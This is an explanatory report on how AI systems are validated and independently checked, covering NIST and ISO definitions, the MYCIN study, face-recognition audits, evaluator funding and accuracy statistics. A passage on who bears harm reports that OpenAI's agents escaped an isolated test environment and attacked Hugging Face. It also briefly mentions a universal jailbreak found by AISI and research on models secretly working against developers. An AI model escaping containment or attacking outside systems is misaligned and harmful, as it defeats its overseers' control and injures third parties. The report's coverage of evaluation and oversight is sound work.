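# Validating and checking AI systems in the public interest

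## What does it mean to validate an AI system?

Validating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means gathering evidence that it does what its users need, reliably enough, in the conditions where they will use it. The practice is older than most of today's AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, began by evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation* (the agency's site now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI").

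A fingerprint matcher performs one task, and each pair of prints has a right answer. Many current AI systems answer questions, draft letters, write software and advise on medical treatment, so the people who check them must first decide what counts as working.

### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

People often use these four words as synonyms. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, distinguishes between them and takes two of its definitions from ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's quality-management vocabulary.

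Evaluation is the broadest term. It covers any documented judgement of whether, or how far, something meets stated criteria, such as a company's comparison of software vendors against a list of its needs. Testing is one way to evaluate. The tester measures a defined characteristic using a strict, repeatable procedure, such as counting how many inputs from a fixed dataset get the expected response. Evaluators can also use user interviews and surveys.

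Verification evaluates a system against the specification its builders worked to, while validation evaluates it against the requirements of a particular use. NIST adds that a validator has to know the use, its context and the organisation's needs. A developer can therefore verify a product without meeting a customer, but cannot validate it that way. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) similarly defines validation as confirming that a system meets its users' intended uses and expectations.

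A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a hospital orders a triage tool to sort emergency patients into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. The contract requires the tool to agree with senior nurses on at least 95% of 1,000 past cases and to answer within two seconds. Twenty of those patients had sepsis, a fast-moving and often deadly reaction to infection. The tool marks all 20 as able to wait but sorts everyone else correctly, and it always answers in time. It passes verification because it agrees with the nurses on 98% of cases, but it fails validation because it misses patients who urgently need a doctor.

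Other faults could stay hidden even if the tool caught every case of sepsis in the records. The past cases may contain full notes from experienced staff, while a nurse on a busy night may type only three words. Nurses may also stop rechecking patients the tool has marked as able to wait. The hospital's specification was poor, and a better one would set a separate limit on missed emergencies. But the hospital finds out which limits it needs by studying how staff will use the tool, and that study is part of validation.

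### Models, systems and the qualities that checkers measure

Most current AI systems are built around a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In training, a computer adjusts those numbers step by step until the function's outputs fit a large body of examples. A language model is trained on text and produces text one fragment at a time. Because a model can do well on examples it has effectively memorised, checkers use a held-out test set of other examples, which they keep out of the training data and away from the developer.

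The system is the model plus everything around it, including its instructions, databases, filters and screens. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Evaluators often compare systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They run the benchmark through a harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory during a test and limits time or cost.

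The distinction between a model and a system determines what a test result covers. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether a system is secure but examines only the model. Its findings do not cover the infrastructure, so they do not show whether the whole system is secure. A benchmark score likewise measures a model's performance in one harness. A hospital that connects the same model to its own instructions and patient records has built a different system, which the score does not measure.

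NIST lists accuracy, reliability and robustness among the qualities that evaluators measure, and stresses that the way to measure each can depend on the context. Accuracy is how often a system's outputs match reference answers, so it depends on the choice of questions. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NIST now separates accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Reliability means that the system keeps performing as required over the period and in the conditions of its intended use. Robustness means that performance holds up when inputs are unusual, damaged or hostile. A triage tool could be accurate on tidy records yet unreliable if it sorts the same patient differently from one hour to the next. It would lack robustness if a misspelt drug name moved a patient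 to the wrong group.

### Why learned systems are harder to check

Developers turn to training largely when they cannot write down the rule they want a system to follow. For example, no one has a complete rule for telling a very sick patient from a worried one, so a developer collects thousands of past decisions and uses training to find a pattern in them. These examples take the place of a specification, which leaves a verifier with little to compare the result with. NIST accepts that people cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria, and that evaluation may never fully settle some heavily debated ones, such as certain questions of ethical behaviour.

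The range of possible inputs also makes validation harder. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes allows 1,024 combinations, and a tester can try every one. But twenty words from a vocabulary of only 1,000 can fill a free-text box in 10<sup>60</sup> ways. Most of these entries are nonsense, but far too many are sensible for anyone to test them all. Evaluators have to test a sample and infer how the system handles the rest, so many of their findings will be probabilities.

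Outputs also vary because a language model usually picks each fragment of text partly by chance, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a fault appears in one run out of 50, a single run will miss it 98% of the time, and a tester needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Engineers manage the complexity of ordinary software by testing each unit separately, then testing whether the units work together. They cannot divide a trained model so neatly, because no identifiable block of its numbers handles chest pain and nothing else. According to NIST, a model's behaviour is also hard to predict, so engineers struggle to work out how it will affect the components that depend on it. NIST adds that those components may influence one another in several directions, and that the people who use the system influence it too. Formal verification,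 the mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, is not generally achievable for large models.

Knowledge of the system is also scattered across organisations, so neither the developer nor the hospital can fully validate it alone. The developer is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will apply the model. The hospital understands its patients but lacks the developer's technical insight and may not have access to the training data.

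Even a sound validation result can become outdated. *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), a draft from ISO and its partner for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses self-driving cars as its example. Engineers tested these cars on roads full of human drivers. As more self-driving cars arrive, the traffic changes, and the expected result of a test becomes harder to state in advance. Software updates and new data can also change the system after release.

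Some specialists think this overstates the difference. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Spring and Bawa argue that checking AI is a branch of ordinary software checking. They point to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to several deaths in the 1980s. The faults included a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such faults are often hard to reproduce. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, the result in computing theory that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

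They are right that much of the older practice of checking software carries over, and a hospital with a good process for checking medical software should build on it when checking AI. The theorem is weaker support for their view. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still write a particular program so that they can prove things about it, and several safety standards recommend this for certain critical systems. Developers of large language models generally cannot do this. The difference from ordinary software may be one of degree, but it is large enough to change which methods a checker can use.

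NIST suggests using methods from the social sciences, which have long dealt with complex behaviour, where direct measurement fails. An evaluator may leave a quality such as user satisfaction abstract and ask people to judge it, though the result is somewhat less precise. Medical researchers were already doing this in the 1970s.

### The MYCIN evaluation

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics and other antimicrobial drugs for serious infections. Its builders wrote its knowledge base from the experience of specialists, published cases and hospital records, rather than training it on examples. Evaluating it still posed a problem that evaluators of language models know well. Good doctors disagree about treatment, so there is no answer key.

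*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the MYCIN project, describes two early studies whose results were hard to interpret. In the first, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases and approved just under 75% of it. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, again approved about 75%. The researchers could not tell whether that was good, because they did not know how often specialists would approve of one another's advice. They also had evidence that the reviewers, who knew they were judging a computer, applied different and perhaps stricter standards to it.

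The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. It used ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases under rules that guaranteed a mix of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous disease. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause. MYCIN, five members of the Stanford infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

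Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists didn't know who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. Each specialist first recorded his own recommendation, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" includes both of the first two ratings.

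| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
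| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, but it led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten prescribers differed as a group (p < 0.01), which does not establish that MYCIN beat the specialists. The results support only the conclusion that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists on these ten cases.

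Without the human comparison, the 65% would look like a poor mark for a medical adviser. The comparison also helped to interpret the earlier 75%, though only roughly, because those studies used different patients with a different disease. Blinding mattered, and still does, because a rater who knows that an answer comes from a machine may mark it more harshly, or more generously, than the same words from a colleague.

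A case of meningococcal meningitis shows why it helps to use several evaluators. MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice not acceptable. With a single evaluator, the result for that case would have depended on which of the eight the researchers chose.

The last column of the table shows whether the drugs covered the cause that doctors eventually identified, a check that does not rely on opinion. This ranking differs from the one based on approval. Faculty 5 never missed a treatable cause but got the lowest approval of any specialist, while Faculty 1 came second in approval but missed one. Neither measure is enough alone. A doctor can avoid misses by prescribing many drugs at once, and in six of the ten cases the treating physicians had given two or three drugs when one or none would have been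 enough.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number. The cases were also unusually hard, so the percentages do not apply to an ordinary ward. Nor did the study test MYCIN in use. *The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine steps for developing and evaluating such a program, and a structured trial of its decisions is only the fourth. The next steps are a trial of whether its intended users accept it, a long period of service in a prototype setting and large-scale follow-up studies of its usefulness. Yu and colleagues had good evidence about MYCIN's advice, but they left open whether practising physicians would accept the program and how it would affect patients.

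### The state of the standards

No current standard specifies exactly how to validate an AI system. NIST's 2025 outline is part of a project that drafts texts for standards bodies to take over. As of 30 July 2026, NIST listed only the outline for this topic, and it had said that the eventual draft would not focus on specific methods. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, praises that restraint in *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025). But it argues that evaluation in practice follows several traditions with different aims, and that NIST's four terms do not cover them all.

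NIST published a more practical document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), as a draft in August 2026, with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes how an organisation can build its own assessment. The evaluator puts a system through "Events" and "Tools", which yield data on "Blocks", the draft's term for units tied to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

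Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages, and the triage tool can illustrate them:

- **Articulate and organize.** The hospital states what it needs to know, for example whether the tool delays care for patients in danger.
- **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and builds the exercises, perhaps a set of past sepsis cases and a simulated night shift.
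- **Apply and measure.** It runs them and collects the data.
- **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results support, and what they leave open, before it decides whether to use the tool.

Marks, a risk consultant, is glad there is no standard list of tests, because he has seen organisations become good at completing assessments of the wrong risk. But without one, two hospitals could follow all four stages and produce results that nobody can compare. Each hospital also still decides how many missed emergencies are too many, and one that sets itself easy objectives will get an easy evaluation.

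NIST is also drafting guidance on particular methods. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) seeks comments on how to measure the extra ability people gain from AI.

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), Part 2 of the 42119 series of international standards, adapts an existing family of software-testing standards to AI. Evaluators identify a system's risks and choose test practices and techniques to match. Identifying the risks is the hardest part, because evaluators will not test for a risk that nobody has thought of. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the certification company SGS, describes Part 2 as groundwork for more specialised guidance.

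Part 3, the draft with the self-driving car example, covers three kinds of analysis that serve verification and validation: formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It went back to its committee in October 2025 after a vote, and ISO and IEC had not published it by April 2026. ISO and IEC prescribe no single approach for all AI systems, so each organisation has to choose its own. NIST uses "evaluation" more broadly, as the category that includes both verification and validation, so anyone comparing two assessment reports has to check which meaning each one uses.

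## Why is checking AI a public-interest activity, and who does it?

A hospital has good reasons to check its own triage tool, since its patients' safety and its reputation are at stake. For other useful checks, there is no obvious party to pay. Economists would expect a market to supply too few of these checks for three reasons: buyers of AI systems cannot see the quality of what they buy, some of the harm falls on people who never chose the system, and test results help people who did not pay for them.

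### Why a market may supply too little checking

A buyer of AI usually has to rely on the seller's figures. Hindustan Times' *When AI grades AI* describes the problem in India, where vendors compete for public contracts with claims such as "94%". Buyers often do not know what the vendor measured or who marked the answers, even though the number looks objective. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained that if buyers cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, they will pay only an average price, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, an AI developer that spends an extra six months on checking cannot charge more for it unless customers can see the difference.

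*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and more than 30 others, concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. It adds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

Better information for buyers would not protect people who are harmed by products they didn't buy. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a still from a shop's security video. He spent about 30 hours in custody because of a product he had no say in choosing. Companies can be harmed in this way too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face over several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit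 evaluating frontier AI systems?* Economists call such harms externalities. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of auditing in nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, argues that developers of advanced AI risk severely harming people who never consented to the risk, and that governments should therefore intervene.

The remaining difficulty is who pays for a test. Suppose a thorough, independent test of a triage tool costs $500,000, and its results would be worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 hospitals. The test is worth ten times its cost, but a hospital that paid for it alone would lose money, and each does best if another hospital pays and publishes the results. A testing company could sell the results to subscribers, but then everyone else would lack information that costs almost nothing to share. Published test results are close to what economists call a public good, because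 one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid.

Checking AI systems can be expensive. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) cites an evaluator who said that to responsibly test whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws. Information about just one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

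These problems have different remedies. A certificate that buyers trust could reveal hidden quality, and the buyer or the seller might pay for it. It would do less for people like Williams, because neither has much reason to pay for tests of harm to strangers. A government, a donor or a pooled fund is more likely than either to pay for results that everyone can read.

### The case that existing incentives are enough

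The opposing view is that developers will buy as much checking as is worth having, because a faulty product already loses them customers, exposes them to lawsuits, raises their insurance premiums and damages their reputation. On this view, developers also know their products best. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports roughly this argument from a White House official, who said that AI companies have the most expertise and every ability to hold back their own models.

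Competition leads to some checking of AI systems. Vals AI, a start-up founded in 2024, tests models on law, finance and software development tasks and keeps the questions secret. Developers pay for the tests, and customers use the results to choose a model, according to Inc. Russia. The company's revenue has grown eightfold since 2025. But customers mostly want to know how well a product performs. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations omit how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary.

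Liability works slowly and may not reach the developer. Detroit, not the software's makers, paid Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit in 2024, more than four years after the arrest. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. If that is right, insurers cannot replace independent checkers, because they need the checkers' findings to set a price.

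The evidence on reputation is mixed. Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.5 model in spring 2026, it let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test the safeguards. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI had invited the scrutiny and responded to it, as defenders of the market would predict, but the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

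These cases suggest that buyers and sellers pay for checks that help them choose or sell a product, but pay much less for checks on harm to outsiders. Concern for reputation can do more to limit that harm, but only if someone publishes findings that the public can trust.

### Who does the checking

Developers can check their own systems earliest and fix what they find, but they also gain from a favourable result. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that carries it out. He would not call a check by the product team an audit.

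Validation also needs customers' own checks, but most customers see only a finished product and have little reason to publish what they learn. They also can't check a model that isn't on sale yet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier for harm, and the attack on Hugging Face illustrates his point.

Third-party assessment is a check of an AI system by a body that neither built it nor is buying it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), such bodies add specialist knowledge and new ideas about how to probe a system.

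Some of the bodies that check AI are public institutes, such as AISI, which is part of the British government, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits within NIST. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in industries where risks are severe and uncertain, information is sensitive and a few firms dominate, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation safety. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require looking inside the model. Private auditors, under public oversight, could examine company governance and run tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

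Non-profits do much of the rest of this checking. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. METR labels each assessment on its website as a partnership or as work with no company involvement. It tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which is possible because anyone can download those models.

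An outside assessment can give the public a second estimate to compare with a company's own. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe that its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR, which Anthropic does not pay, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It reported in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. These estimates put Anthropic close to its own threshold of two years of progress in one. METR's findings and Anthropic's August statement refer to different months,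 so METR did not prove the statement wrong. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's reasoning.

Companies such as Vals AI and Booz Allen sell evaluations, and large consultancies are entering the field. Academics and journalists usually have less money and less access, but they can choose targets that no developer would pay them to examine. Diakopoulos lists methods that can work without a company's help, such as simulating users or asking real users to donate their data. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica used public records to study COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In one Florida county, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The program's maker disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same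 risk for both groups. Researchers later showed that when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards of fairness. ProPublica's study started a public argument about what such a program should achieve, which the maker's own tests had not done.

### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's tests of face recognition show what a public body can do when developers cooperate. A developer packages its algorithm as a program that fits NIST's published interface and submits it. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photos the developer never sees, and publishes the results under the developer's name. Participation is voluntary and free.

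For each algorithm, NIST counts two kinds of error. In a false negative, the algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person. In a false positive, it matches photos of two different people. Which one matters more depends on the use. A false negative at a passport gate delays the traveler, but a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST (2019) compared these errors across groups by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of more than 8 million people. When the algorithms compared one photo with another, most produced more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photos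 may matter. False negatives varied much less between groups. In searches of a large database, the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate, so buyers did not have to choose between accuracy and similar performance across groups.

A vendor or a police force would have struggled to run this study, because the photos came from police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Rival vendors would also be unlikely to have given one another their algorithms to test. Because NIST publishes the results, a small-town police department can read the same tables as a national agency. Vendors also advertise their rankings, so competition rewards accuracy once a trusted body measures it.

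NIST's tests cover only the algorithm, not the whole system in which an officer uploads a blurred video still and decides how far to trust the result. NIST can test only what developers submit, and Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police at the time, did not take part in the 2019 study.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Outsiders had already tested commercial face software without its makers' cooperation. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Customers could use each product online to label a photo of a face as male or female.

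Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own. They collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. Then they calculated error rates for each combination of the two. IBM's product was wrong on 12.1% of the photos overall, but on 34.7% of those of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of those of lighter-skinned men.

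Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about their findings before publication. In August 2018, about six months after publication, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photos through the three products again. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports the results.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Darker-skinned women, 2018 test | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 test | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 test |
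| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies in the first study released new versions of their products, which improved most for the group they had served worst. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that study, still had error rates for darker-skinned women in the same range as the other companies a year earlier. This pattern suggests that publicly naming the companies prompted the improvements.

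This does not prove that the first test caused the improvement. Nobody measured Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The second test also reused the first one's photos. Because these came from public websites, a company could have rebuilt the test set and tuned its product to it, in which case the improvement for other faces would be smaller. Error rates also depend heavily on which photos are used. IBM had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photos that it assembled itself, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured.

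Amazon objected that labelling gender is a different task from matching identities. That is true, but NIST's study later in 2019 found large differences between groups in matching as well, though it could not show whether Amazon's product had them too.

### Money, staff and who pays

Evaluators' funding has grown quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two figures are not quite comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 on its *Funders* page, while its largest listed grant in April 2025 was $8.5 million.

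CNBC notes that the leading AI developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's $71 million is about a third of 1% of $20 billion.

More money will not quickly close the staffing gap. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said her organisation is short of talent, not funds, even though it has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Universities have even more trouble competing. Nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median pay for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics is $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

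Evaluators draw on different sources of money:

- **Donors.** METR lives mainly on donations and refuses money from AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free access to their models.
- **Developers.** They pay Vals AI for its tests, and Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for staff who will work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.
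- **Governments.** Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI. AISI also gives money to METR, which has a small contract with the European AI Office as well.

Developers could provide the most money for evaluations, but having them pay for their own has a poor precedent. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that did not get the top rating could take its business to a more compliant competitor. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes government-licensed private evaluators, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue might start to approve whatever they are shown. But Scholl notes that the rating agencies were government-certified too. A licence would therefore help only if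 the government were willing to withdraw it, or if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluator. California passed laws on standards and a registry for evaluators in September 2026, but Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the state is still considering what should count as an adequate audit.

Two academics who spoke to CNBC doubt that the sector is ready. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, calls it "not robust enough right now". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, sees no viable business model yet and asks whether an evaluator that publishes an unfavourable report would lose future work. Money from developers could ease the shortage of capacity but increase that risk of losing work.

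The staff numbers support Werbach. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that public auditing of advanced AI in the US or the EU could require hundreds of employees. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded evaluation with four organisations in November 2026, and Apollo Research is contributing a team of six for four months.

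The new effort is also narrow. A September 2026 paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, warns that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). METR plans to spend its new money on subjects such as self-improving AI systems and the monitoring of agents. That work is valuable, but it would not have found the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru found.

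## How accurate is a system, and how sure can a checker be?

To use an accuracy score of 90%, a buyer also needs to know, at a minimum, which mistakes make up the other 10% and how much the score would have changed if the tester had chosen different questions or run the system again. The mathematics for both is old and mostly simple, but AI developers have been slow to use it. Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that they usually put the best result in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

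### False alarms and missed cases

NIST counts false positives and false negatives separately in its face recognition tests, and the same distinction applies to any yes-or-no decision. Suppose a hospital buys software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. If a patient has sepsis, the software can raise an alarm (a true positive) or miss the case (a false negative). If a patient doesn't have it, the software can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or correctly raise no alarm (a true negative).

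Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the software raises an alarm. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises no alarm. Suppose both are 90%, and 1% of the hospital's 10,000 patients have sepsis.

| | Has sepsis | Does not have sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

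Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms (8.3%) are correct. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. It is low because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 99 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces far more alarms than the real cases do. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because software that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99% of these patients, compared with 90% for this product.

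The predictive value depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence, or base rate). If the vendor tests the same software on 5,000 patients with sepsis and 5,000 without, 90% of the alarms will be correct, and the vendor can truthfully advertise that figure. The hospital will still get 11 false alarms for every real one. In a unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, 69% of the alarms would be correct. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity and specificity, then work out the predictive value for its own patients. Those two rates can also differ between hospitals, because some see more severe cases, which are easier to spot than early ones.

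When a condition is rare, better specificity improves the predictive value more than better sensitivity does. In the example, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9.2%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 48%. Developers can often trade one rate for the other, because much of this software calculates a risk score and raises an alarm above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. As with face recognition, the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Eleven false alarms for each real case may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a cheap blood test.

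### Calibration

Some systems also give a confidence level with each answer. A system is well calibrated if these levels match how often its answers are right. Suppose a triage tool gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, the tool is perfectly calibrated on these cases. If only 70 of the first group and still 60 of the second are right, it is overconfident by 20 points in the first group, and its average gap over all 200 answers is 10 points. Evaluators call this average the expected calibration error.

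Well-calibrated confidence figures are not always useful. A tool that reports 75% confidence on every patient and is right about 75% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use those figures to decide which patients to recheck. For that, the tool needs discrimination, meaning it gives higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination in agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A hospital that wants a tool to pass its doubtful cases to a doctor should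 therefore test discrimination separately from calibration.

### The margin of error on a score

A test uses a sample of questions, so its score will differ somewhat from the one that all possible questions would give. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If a system has a probability p of answering a random question correctly, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

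standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the margin is about 3.5 points and the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers did this many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy. To halve the margin, they would need four times as many questions. The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of questions and in the system's answers, not for errors that a faulty answer key or an unreliable grader can add.

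The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and many are not. Suppose a reading test has 100 passages with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong. In the extreme case, where the five answers are always all right or all wrong, the test contains only 100 independent results, and the margin on an 80% score grows from 3.5 points to 7.8. Miller found a large effect in DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he did not. By that measure, DROP gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions.

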